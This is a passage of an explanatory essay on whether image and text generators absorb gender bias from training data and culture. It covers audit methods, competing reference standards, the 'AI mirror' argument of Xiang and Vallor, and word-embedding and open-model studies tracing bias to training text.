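# Generative AI as a mirror of society: whether image and text generators absorb gender bias from training data and culture

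## How generators learn, and how gender bias is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video from patterns it learned in a very large collection of existing examples. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting what comes next. An image generator, such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, makes pictures from a prompt, which is a user's written description of what to produce. Image generators reached the wider public in 2022, and researchers soon began using them to generate thousands of pictures of doctors, cleaners and chief executives. They counted the women and men in the pictures and often found a lopsided split. Many writers explain this by calling generative AI a mirror, meaning that the systems learned from the words and photographs of a lopsided society and reproduce its imbalances. Testing that explanation requires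 knowing how the systems learn and being careful about what "biased" means.

### Learning from examples

A language model begins as a huge set of numbers, its weights, whose starting values produce gibberish. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After enough passages, the model predicts well enough to write. It draws the next word at random, favoring more probable words, then adds it to the text and predicts again, so the same question can produce different answers.

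Models learn gender associations from the wording of their training data. If sentences about nurses continue with "she" more often than with "he", the weights that predict best will give "she" a higher probability after "nurse". The reason for the pattern does not affect the procedure, so a news report on a hospital with a mostly female staff, a novelist's cliché and a joke all push the weights in the same direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train leading models on an immense number of examples from across the internet, which they filter first. A later stage, post-training, changes how the model responds.

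Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and most are diffusion models. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) describe how these work in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. During training, varying amounts of random noise are added to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and, guided by the user's prompt, repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts until a picture is left. The researchers studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which took 28 of these steps, and trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the network's internal activity partway through. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were largely readable by step 6, while clothing, hair and colour became much more readable later. Many of these details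 were not in the prompts. For example, a prompt for only a capital letter A produced a dark green letter.

Before the first step, a separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the research, that the encoder has its own training data, also from the internet, so it can introduce a link between "doctor" and men.

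Some systems handle both text and images in a single network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one that takes in and produces both, predicting its output piece by piece as a language model does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into that network, a newer approach than the company's DALL·E 3 series. In such a system, gender associations learned from text can in principle shape the images too.

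### Why a prompt without gender still yields one

Prompts leave most details unspecified. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) gives the example of "doctor talking to a nurse", which does not specify either person's gender. A reader can leave their genders open, but a picture can hardly do so because a visible face and body usually suggest a gender. Text can use "they" or avoid pronouns altogether, but a story with a named main character usually indicates that character's gender within a line or two.

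When a prompt leaves out a detail, the model supplies it from patterns in its training data. *A Friendly Face* (2023), an early test of three image generators, describes the model as having to "fill in the blanks" with cultural knowledge from training. The same happens with uncontroversial details. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a request for a wedding cake that always yields a tall, tiered, white one.

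Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where in the network gender gets filled in when the prompt doesn't specify it. They generated pictures from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label each one male or female, and tested how well a simple statistical model could predict the label from the activity in each layer. Prediction generally worked better just after the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another than after the layers that bring in the prompt. Altering the activity in two to four of those picture-relating layers also shifted the proportions of men and women in the output. This fits the idea that gender left open by the prompt takes shape as the picture is generated.

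The starting noise differs from run to run, so the person in the picture does too. A single picture of a male doctor is therefore not evidence of bias. Bias has to be judged from the proportions over many runs, so researchers carry out audits, in which they give a finished model many controlled prompts and count the results.

### Numbers, content and treatment

"Gender bias" covers at least three different findings, and a generator can show any of them without the others.

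The simplest kind of gender bias to measure is a difference in how many women and men appear. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) had three early generators make about 8,000 portraits of people in 1,016 occupations. Women made up 23% of the people in Midjourney's portraits, 35% in Stable Diffusion's and 42% in DALL·E 2's.

Stereotyped content concerns how the women and men look and what they are doing. In the same portraits, the women were younger and smiled more, while the men were older and had more neutral or angry faces. Counting women and men would miss such differences, because a generator could draw equal numbers of each in pictures of family life and still show every woman holding a baby and every man holding a spanner. To measure content, *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) states the gender in the prompt ("a woman",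 "a man") and compares how often items such as a shirt or a dress appear.

Unequal treatment means that a system gives people different advice, scores or descriptions because of their gender. Wan and colleagues (2023), cited in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT's letters of recommendation tended to describe female candidates as kind and great to work with, and male candidates as experts. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 283 American adults and the language model GPT-5 pairs of face photographs and asked which person was likely to earn more. GPT-5 underestimated the earnings of every group of women, and its errors were larger than people's.

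### Four comparison standards

Bias is measured against a reference. Men in the United States earn more than women on average, so a model that picks the man in most pairs might be right. Khanna and colleagues could call GPT-5's answers distorted only because they had official earnings figures to compare them with. Counts of pictures also need a reference. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the observed share of an attribute minus its share in a chosen reference distribution. The measured bias therefore depends on which reference is chosen, and four are in common use.

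- Equal shares: half women, half men, whatever the world is like.
- The real population, usually from labour statistics.
- The training data: the share of women among the pictures or sentences that the model learned from.
- People's beliefs, from surveys in which respondents rate how male or female a job seems to them.

A hypothetical example shows how much judgments of gender bias can differ. Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 pictures of "a clockmaker", and 300 of them show a woman. Suppose also that women are 30% of working clockmakers and 40% of the clockmakers in the training pictures, and that the public guesses 20%.

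| Comparison standard | Women by that standard | The output (30% women) is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too low |
| Real population | 30% | accurate |
| Training data | 40% | 10 points too low |
| People's beliefs | 20% | 10 points too high |

Two people can count this generator's output correctly and still disagree about whether it is biased, because one expects parity and the other considers it accurate if it matches the trade's actual gender makeup.

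The row for the training data also shows amplification, which means that the output is skewed in the same direction as the comparison standard, but more strongly. Men make up 60% of the people in the training pictures and 70% in the output. The same output is less male than the public imagines the trade to be, so measured against the public's guess, it reduces the skew. The term doesn't apply when the standard is equal shares, because that standard has no skew. If the generator had drawn 70% women, it would have reversed the skew in the training data. Smith and colleagues use "amplification" more loosely, for any shift away from the proportions in the training data, so claims of amplification in different papers do not always mean the same thing.

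A generator seems to mirror facts or people's beliefs depending on whether its output is compared with labour statistics or survey ratings. The two are hard to tell apart where beliefs are roughly correct, as with nurses, so the informative cases are jobs where beliefs and facts differ. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) compared models' choices of occupation with both standards. For "he", the choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.50 with US labour figures. For "she", the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.46, so the evidence that the models follow beliefs more than facts came mostly from "he".

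A study's findings also depend on whether it compares levels or rankings. Chen and colleagues asked ten language models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of the stories, or more. The median occupation is 47.3% male in US labour data and 56.5% male in people's ratings, so the stories overrepresented women by either standard. But their ranking of jobs was still stereotyped. When Chen and colleagues ordered the occupations from most female to most male, the order in all ten models matched the ratings better than the labour data. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agreement was 0.64 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour data, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. For GPT-4o the difference was much smaller, 0.57 against 0.54.

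Totals can also mislead because a generator could match them exactly while drawing every builder as a man and every nurse as a woman. Women made up 42% of the DALL·E 2 portraits that Zhou and colleagues collected, not far below their 46.8% share of US workers or the 44.5% that the researchers found in Google image results for the same occupations. Comparing each job separately is a stricter test. Smith and colleagues report a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figure. The Google results, ten per job, are also only a stand-in for the data these models learned from.

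The standards used for comparison are less precise than they appear. Official statistics combine some jobs and omit others. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations. Seven of those jobs have a female majority in US data and newscaster has a male one, but model, florist and cheerleader have no published figure. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used four AI models to look up the share of men in each of 75 professions, and the models' answers typically varied by four or five percentage points. To represent people's beliefs, Chen and colleagues used ratings from 2003 of how male a job seems on a scale from 1 to 7, which they converted into percentages.

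None of this establishes which standard a generator should meet. Smith and colleagues criticize most papers for adopting a target, whether an even split or the workforce's gender ratio, without defending it. An even split ignores how many women do the job, and a model can reach it while still serving women worse in other respects. Matching the workforce assumes that the workforce is fair, but Zhou and colleagues doubt that the labour statistics they use are fair.

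### What the labels can record

A person in a generated picture has no actual gender, so researchers can only record perceived gender, the one a viewer or software assigns. Most use two categories. Zhou and colleagues used commercial face-recognition software, and Zaleska and colleagues used a classifier with the options male and female. For stories, Chen and colleagues used software to infer gender from the main character's name and dropped the names it scored as neutral. They checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that the software was right in 98.77% of them.

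Software can label thousands of pictures cheaply. The standards used for comparison also favour two categories. Labour statistics give the percentage of women, and the belief surveys place jobs on a single scale from female to male, so a count of anyone else could not be compared with either.

Studies that sort characters into women and men leave out non-binary people, along with anyone whose appearance viewers would disagree about, so these studies can't detect when a generator leaves non-binary people out too. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) instead counted pronouns in the sentences that 22 language models wrote from neutral prompts about jobs. The models rarely used "they", and none used a neopronoun (a newer coinage such as "xe") unprompted.

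Labelling errors can also be systematic. A classifier that relies on long hair and make-up would recognise a stereotypical image of a woman but might label a short-haired woman in overalls as a man. Its count of women would then depend partly on how stereotyped the pictures were, so a generator that drew women in less conventional ways could score worse.

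## The argument that generative AI mirrors society

The mirror argument, which attributes biased output to the society that produced the training data, is common both inside and outside academic writing. Carmo (2026), in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, quotes Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, who traces models' bias to "decades of text written by people, about people". Two of the fullest statements of the argument, both from 2024, are an essay by Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, and a book by the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

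### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. A model learns regularities from records that people made, such as web pages, books and captioned photographs.
2. These records carry people's beliefs, ideals and desires about women and men, whether or not their makers meant to express any.
3. When a prompt leaves gender open, the model fills it in from those regularities.
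4. So the output shows us our own beliefs, ideals and desires.

The first and third steps describe how the systems work, and few people dispute them. The second is hard to deny in general, but it doesn't specify how much of each thing the records carry. The fourth doesn't follow from the other three alone. It holds only if the records represent the society in question, the company that built the model didn't change the pattern, and the model passes the pattern on without adding much of its own. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

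The claim that a model's stereotypes come from society doesn't by itself support two conclusions that some people draw from it: that researchers can study a culture by studying its models, and that society, rather than the developer, is responsible for the stereotypes. A model could get all its stereotypes from society and still be a poor record of it because it misrepresents how common they are. A developer can also be responsible for reproducing stereotypes that began elsewhere, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for printing letters that other people wrote.

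### Xiang's and Vallor's versions

Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, wants people to stop comparing biased humans with biased machines. Xiang thinks asking which is more biased makes as little sense as asking someone at a mirror whether they or their reflection is more beautiful. AI reflects society's patterns, "just and unjust", and also the worldviews of the people who build it. For example, the image collections that developers commonly use to train recognition software show women cooking far more often than men, so the software learns to associate cooking with women.

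In Xiang's terms, a dataset that comes mostly from a few rich countries distorts the mirror, and more representative data can correct it. But even an accurate mirror would show an unequal society, so anyone who corrects the data still has to decide whether they want an accurate reflection.

Vallor, who teaches at the University of Edinburgh and used to work on AI ethics at Google, takes the metaphor further in *The AI Mirror*. In an interview with New Humanist, Vallor compares the algorithm to the surface of a mirror, human-made data to the light that falls on it, and the output to the reflection. Training improves the surface until it reflects the patterns that link words in the data.

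Vallor doesn't think the reflection is accurate. In a passage quoted in MedHum's *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, she writes that mirrors "magnify, occlude, and distort". They also show only the past. *AI & relationships*, a blog post about the book, quotes her calling AI mirrors "profoundly conservative seers", a point she credits to the researcher Abeba Birhane. A model trained on a century of novels and newspapers could keep placing women at home long after most had taken jobs. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, replies that these systems keep taking in new data and adjust to it, much as organisms adjust to their surroundings. Hudson is right that models need not stay stuck in the past, but new text is usually added to the old text rather than replacing it.

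Vallor also makes the stronger claim that AI systems only repeat common patterns and don't reason at all. Newer models have made this claim hard to defend, but the argument about gender doesn't depend on it, because a system that reasons well can still assume that a nurse is a woman.

### Facts, beliefs, ideals and desires

"Reflecting society" can mean several things. Xiang writes mostly about inequalities and stereotypes. In *Lost in the mirror*, Malone quotes Vallor on values: AI mirrors show us what we "prioritize, find good, beautiful or worth our attention". An inequality and an idea of beauty would show up differently in a model's output. The table applies four readings of the phrase to an image generator given the prompt "a nurse".

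| What the model reflects | What the pictures should look like | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Working nurses, with their real ages, bodies and clothes | Labour statistics; photographs of randomly chosen nurses |
| Beliefs | Nurses as people expect them to be, mistakes included | Surveys that ask what nurses are like |
| Ideals | Nurses as people think they should be, perhaps calm and kind | Surveys that ask how nurses, or women, ought to be |
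| Desires | Nurses that people want to look at, perhaps young women in costumes no hospital uses | What people search for, click on and request |

Counting the women in the pictures would barely help distinguish these readings, because people are roughly right about how many nurses are women. Age, clothing and expression are more informative.

Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* that found inaccurate stereotypes about older women throughout online images and videos, and found that language models amplified these stereotypes. This example may help to separate facts from beliefs, because a model that reflected only facts would not reproduce inaccurate stereotypes.

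Ideals can enter a generator through the choice of training pictures. Xiang notes that people in stock photographs are more conventionally attractive than the people an AI system is likely to encounter in use. A generator trained on such photographs would draw good-looking nurses even if nobody believed that nurses were unusually good-looking. According to Malone, Vallor gives the example of social-media filters that spread Western beauty standards.

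Desires are harder to isolate, because people like looking at things they would never call good, and a survey about how women ought to dress would miss this. But desires differ between audiences. If models reflect these desires, those trained on sites with mostly male users should sexualise women more than those trained on other sites. Records of what users ask generators to make are another source of evidence.

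Some skews fit none of the four rows. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, quote Vallor's remark that the output reflects "what humans valued enough to describe or record in the data". People often leave out whatever seems normal to them. A writer who expects nurses to be women will write "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse", so someone who counted only those two phrases would conclude that most nurses are men.

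A single output doesn't show which reading is right either. Carmo reports that researchers asked language models to finish sentences that began with a person's gender, and that about one in five completions were sexist or misogynistic. Some described women as property. No labour statistic resembles those completions, so the models weren't reflecting facts. But such sentences could have entered the training data as sincere belief, jokes, pornography or hostility.

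### Whose records they are

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that web text does not represent everyone, however much of it is collected, because marginalised people's words are lost at each stage between the writing and the finished training set.

Training data underrepresents some groups in part because they participate less in the websites it comes from. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, men made up 67% of Reddit's users in the United States. Surveys of the people who write Wikipedia found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment also makes some sites less welcoming. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Some people set up their own places to talk, such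 as blogs where older adults discuss ageism, but few other sites link to these, so they are less likely to end up in a training set.

Filters remove more text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled GPT-2's data, Wikipedia and a set of books. The makers of another large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex. That may have removed a lot of pornography, but Bender and colleagues say it also weakened the influence of sites by and for LGBTQ people. They conclude that misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the British and American public.

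The figures support a narrower claim. Reddit users chose the links but didn't necessarily write the pages, so the 67% figure doesn't measure the share of male authors. And having more male authors changes a model's gender associations only if men and women write differently about gender. Bender and colleagues infer the excess of misogyny from who takes part and what the filters keep, not from a comparison of web text with opinion surveys. The models they discuss are also several generations old. Still, the mirror argument depends on the web being representative of society, and Bender and colleagues show that nobody can take this for granted.

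Vallor largely concedes this. After the remark about what people valued enough to record, Vallor adds in the book, "But not all humans." Hudson quotes another passage from it on how training data overrepresent English text and "young, white, male subjects". In *Shannon Vallor on Feminist Care Ethics*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Vallor said that the data "does not represent the human family very well". *AI & relationships* raises a related doubt about whom Vallor's frequent "we" includes. Vallor's concessions narrow the "us" in the mirror to people who write a lot online and whose writing survives the filters. The claim that generative AI mirrors this group is still worth testing.

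### What companies choose

The mirror metaphor makes it easy to forget that companies decide what to filter out of the training data, because a mirror reflects whatever is in front of it. A developer who deletes pages with sexual vocabulary makes the model reflect people's desires less accurately, and probably makes it less offensive.

Some gendered features may not come from training data at all. Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists unexamined defaults, such as a female voice for an AI assistant, which the company picks. Developers have even more influence when they generate artificial data instead of collecting real data. Xiang compares this to asking an artist to draw all of humankind. The artist might vary the skin tones and faces but give everyone similar bodies and clothes.

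A defender can reply that developers belong to society too, so their choices also reflect it. Vallor makes a similar point in another line that Smith and Bakiner quote: "All technologies are mirrors, because all technologies are extensions of human values". That may be true, but it makes the mirror argument impossible to test, because no finding about a model could count against it if the data, the filters and the choice of voice all count as reflections of society. Xiang's version has the same problem because it says AI also reflects its creators' worldviews. A testable version has to be about the culture recorded in the training data and treat the developer's choices as a separate cause.

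Keeping the two apart also lets us ask whose values the choices express. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, agrees with Vallor that technology reflects society but adds that it most strongly reflects the interests of the powerful. Carmo cites an International Labour Organization figure that women make up 30% of the world's AI workforce. The people who build AI therefore aren't a cross-section of the public, but a more balanced workforce wouldn't necessarily have built different models.

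### What a model adds

An ordinary mirror sends back the light that falls on it. A language model estimates probabilities and then draws words from them, and the drawing can exaggerate a pattern even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose that "he" follows a certain phrase about a doctor 60% of the time in the training data and "she" 40%, and that the model has learned exactly these probabilities. Software that always takes the most probable word will write "he" every time. There are also settings in between. One, called temperature (*T*), raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the output matches the data. At *T* = 0.5 the share of "he" becomes

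0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%.

The society, the data and the weights are the same in each case, but the output is 60%, 69% or 100% male depending on a setting that the developer or user chooses.

Vallor can answer that mirrors needn't be flat, and Fernandez likens the larger distortions to those of a fairground mirror. This works as an account of where the bias starts. But the more a model distorts, the less its output reveals about society, unless one also knows how it distorts. Vallor's book gives little help with this, because how much a model distorts is a technical question and Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, describes the book's treatment as intentionally nontechnical. Smith and Bakiner expect some readers to wonder whether the analogy can explain everything Vallor uses it to explain, including biased output, threats to human self-understanding and the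 decline of moral skills.

Vallor had expressed doubts about the metaphor before the book came out. In the abstract of a 2022 conference talk, also called *The AI Mirror*, Vallor accepts that AI systems reflect and amplify human vices, including unfair bias, but warns that the metaphor gives a "misleading and dangerous impression" that software has captured our humanity. Vallor's concern is that mirrors leave things out, since their images have no smell, depth, fear or hope. Vallor still accepted the claim about bias, but the warning matters for gender because a model can reproduce what people have written about mothers and contain very little of what mothers never wrote down.

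The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes four mechanisms that combine reflection and amplification. First, AI systems learn from an unequal past. Second, they encode existing stereotypes. When users ask language models for an "intelligent" person, they mostly get men, and when they ask for a "beautiful" one, they mostly get women. Third, the systems present their output as objective, which makes the bias harder to notice. Fourth, the biased output becomes part of the data for the next model. The first two mechanisms are the mirror argument, applied roughly to facts and then to beliefs. The fourth produces amplification, which here means that bias grows from one model to the next.

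The idea that AI mirrors society is hard to combine with the idea that feedback amplifies bias, because a model that exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data can't amplify them. If 60% of the people in the training pictures are men and so are 60% of the people in the output, adding any amount of output to the next training set leaves the share at 60%. The old proportions would last longer, which might slow social change, but the skew wouldn't grow. If the output is 70% men and makes up half of the next training set, the share rises to 65%. Feedback therefore increases the skew only if models already exaggerate it, and mirroring alone doesn't explain why they would.

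### Studying a culture through its models

Vallor sees some benefit in the reflection. In a passage quoted in *AI & relationships*, Vallor argues that AI has made the scale of sexism and racism impossible to deny, because it is "right there in the data". Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, wishes that Vallor had done more with this. If the analogy holds, Story argues, AI belongs with rituals, art and memoirs, which also show people to themselves, each in its own way. A memoir includes thoughts and feelings that a chronicle leaves out. A model might add breadth. Fernandez points out that language models reflect far more of society than a hand mirror does, so users can look at the world beyond themselves.

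If generative AI mirrors society, models that learned from the same culture should give similar results, but they often don't. The three image generators that Zhou and colleagues tested drew different shares of women for the same occupations, all below half, while Chen and colleagues' language models made women the main characters of most stories. A researcher who used a model's overall share of women to measure the culture would therefore get different answers from different models. The ranking of jobs from most female to most male seems more dependable, since in all ten of Chen and colleagues' models it resembled people's own ratings. The rankings would probably be more useful to a historian of gender than the totals.

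Story also expects people to get better at interpreting these systems. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked photographs of fairies, but the public later learned what a photograph can and can't prove. Vallor is less hopeful and fears that people will mistake the distorted image for self-knowledge.

### Who is responsible

Xiang and Vallor both reject using the mirror argument to excuse companies on the grounds that they only passed on what society wrote. Xiang argues that our duty to fix AI is stronger because we created it, and that people have, in some ways, more control over a model than over society. Assembling a diverse set of faces to train recognition software is very difficult, but it is easier than changing how billions of people see one another. On this view, responsibility depends on who can change the result rather than on where the bias began. Vallor, quoted by Hudson, warns that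 opaque AI systems give those in power a "virtually bulletproof accountability shield".

Xiang's distinction between prediction and decision also weakens the excuse. A system that predicts who will be rearrested is more accurate if it reflects biased policing, but a judge deciding on bail should not count that bias against the defendant. Xiang doesn't say whether image generation is more like prediction or decision, but it seems closer to a decision. Someone who asks for a picture of a chief executive isn't asking for a forecast of who will be appointed next, so the fact that most chief executives are men is a weak defence of a generator that draws only men. Xiang thinks such a generator could entrench the stereotype, and that its developer has a responsibility to act on the view that the law should actively undo old hierarchies.

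Hudson is more sympathetic to the developers and finds Vallor's portrayal of the Silicon Valley elite too stark. Hudson argues that models pick up outdated opinions because they draw on old sources, that copyright restricts access to many good sources, and that companies want more data because the quality of their products depends on it. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of bad intentions, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the data for gender bias, and more data could contain just as much bias.

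Legal risk gives developers a better excuse for not correcting bias. Xiang notes that many methods for reducing bias need information about people's race or gender, while the US Supreme Court has turned against treating people differently on such grounds, most recently in university admissions. Courts could therefore find some of these methods illegal. This concern is more serious for hiring or lending systems than for image generators, which don't decide who gets a job or a loan.

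Wickramanayake, who traced the bias to what people wrote, also calls it "a choice that we make over and over", in training data, design rooms and policy documents. This "we" includes governments, and Carmo reports that of 138 countries assessed, only 24 mentioned gender in their national AI strategies. In their reviews of Vallor's book, Smith and Bakiner find little guidance on governance, and Lee thinks that its recommendations sometimes lack concrete proposals for institutions or design. The Gender Equity Policy Institute faults developers for leaving defaults unexamined and testing their systems too narrowly, and policymakers for mostly missing the broader pattern. It recommends different remedies for different systems, such as more representative data for some and independent testing or limits on use for others. More representative data would not change a voice that a company picked,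 or a temperature setting that turns 60% into 69%.

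## Tracing language models back to what people wrote

Researchers can most easily check whether a model gets its gender associations from human writing when they can read the training text as well as test the model. The earliest studies of this kind used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from text to represent words. Later studies used language models whose developers had published the training data. In some of these studies, researchers edited the data and retrained the model to see what changed.

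### Words as vectors

A program that makes word vectors counts which words occur near each other in a large body of text. It gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, random at first, and adjusts them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. "Nurse" and "surgeon" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors end up close together, while the vector for "carpenter" is further away.

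Each word's vector is an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If writers use "nurse" near "she" and "mother" more than near "he" and "father", the vector for "nurse" will usually have a higher cosine with the female words, even though nobody programs in a link between nursing and women. The difference between a word's cosines with female and male words is its gender association.

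Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" points in roughly the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched for other pairs of words that differ as "she" differs from "he", and asked people to rate the results. Ten raters called the pair "midwife" and "doctor" biased, and one called it an appropriate analogy. Nine called "sewing" and "carpentry" biased, and two called it appropriate. Because the search selects the most gendered pairs, it shows that the text contains stereotypes but not how common they are.

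### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a more systematic measure. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words by pressing keys and tend to respond faster when two categories that share a key seem to them to belong together. The Word Embedding Association Test uses cosines instead of reaction times. It works as follows:

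1. Choose two equal sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words.
2. For each name *w*, take its average cosine with the career words and subtract its average cosine with the family words. The result, *s*(*w*), is positive if the name is closer to careers.
3. Average *s* over the male names and over the female names, and subtract the second average from the first.
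4. Divide by the standard deviation of *s* across all the names, which gives the effect size:

*d* = (mean of *s* over X − mean of *s* over Y) / (standard deviation of *s* over X and Y together)

Here is an example with invented cosines and only four names.

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
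| Lisa | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.13, so *d* ≈ 1.55.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four names allow only six groupings, and only the real one reaches 0.20, so the *p*-value is 1/6 and the result could easily be chance. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 groupings, so a consistent pattern can produce a much smaller *p*-value.

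The effect size *d* measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how large the gap between them is. If every *s* in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.55, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

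### What the vectors matched

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors that a standard program, GloVe, had derived from web text. The vectors reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had found in people. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were. The researchers also measured how strongly the name of each occupation leaned towards female words. This measure had a correlation of about 0.90 with women's share of the occupation in the United States.

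*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared word vectors from a century of American text with census records. The gender associations of occupations changed as women's share of those occupations changed, and the vectors also reflected the women's movement of the 1960s. Some stereotypes weakened over the century while others grew stronger.

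These studies are the strongest evidence that models absorb culture from text, partly because their method is simple. It involves no prompts, sampling settings or post-training that could affect the results. The vectors also match reaction times and employment records, neither of which the program was trained on. Text from different decades also produces different associations, which would be hard to explain if they came from the program itself.

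The correlation with employment is much less useful for telling whether the text carries facts about employment or people's beliefs about jobs. Those beliefs follow employment fairly closely, so vectors that held only facts and vectors that held only beliefs would both correlate with it. Historical data don't remove the problem, because when women enter a profession, both the news about it and people's assumptions change.

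Other results show more clearly that word statistics reflect attitudes. The association between insects and unpleasantness, for example, can't come from facts like employment figures. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared languages and found that the gender associations in a language's word statistics strongly predict its speakers' implicit associations. The link was related to how much a language marks gender in job titles, as in "waiter" and "waitress". They consider it possible that language shapes people's judgments, in which case text would help cause the beliefs as well as reflect them. But countries that speak different languages also divide work differently between men and women, and those differences could explain some of the match.

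### Whether language models follow the word counts

Language models go further than word vectors because they take account of the whole sentence and can write new ones. Bias in word vectors often doesn't correlate strongly with the behaviour of systems built on them, so the older results can't be assumed to hold for language models. Researchers need to compare a language model's output with its own training data, but companies rarely publish the data behind commercial models. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from two families of open models, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The models in these studies have at most 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

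In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the first OLMo 7B with Dolma, the text it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words were more common than male ones for only 28 occupations, and women were scarcer in the text than in the US workforce. They then had the model complete openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Before post-training, the share of women in the model's completions for each job correlated strongly with the share in Dolma, but averaged 8.5 percentage points lower. In farming, fishing and forestry it was almost 16 points lower. Cleaning was the only sector where the share of women was higher in the completions than in Dolma.

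So the model reproduced the gender skew in the text and seems to have amplified it. But some of the amplification may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. They counted every gendered word in Dolma, but discarded any output passage that used both male and female words. Discarding mixed passages can inflate a majority. If each passage contains two gendered words and each word is independently male 60% of the time, 36% of passages have only male words and 16% have only female ones, so 69% of the remaining passages are male.

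Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested the link at the level of individual words. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a key term, one stereotyped and one not, covering gender, race, religion and other categories. For two words *u* and *v*, they calculated the pointwise mutual information in the training text:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log [ *p*(*u*, *v*) / (*p*(*u*) × *p*(*v*)) ]

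The association score for two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. If "girls" has a higher score with "gentle" than with "rough", the text favours the stereotype. The more the text favoured the stereotyped wording in a pair, the more the model tended to favour it too, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This held for both OLMo 2 and Pythia and for most of the types of bias tested.

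### When the associations appear

Developers of open models save copies during training, so researchers can look for when a bias appears. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia models begin to learn gender agreement, such as pairing "herself" with a woman, between steps 100 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. At about the same time, the models shift abruptly towards male words. Scores on a broader test of gender stereotypes also rise around then, though less sharply.

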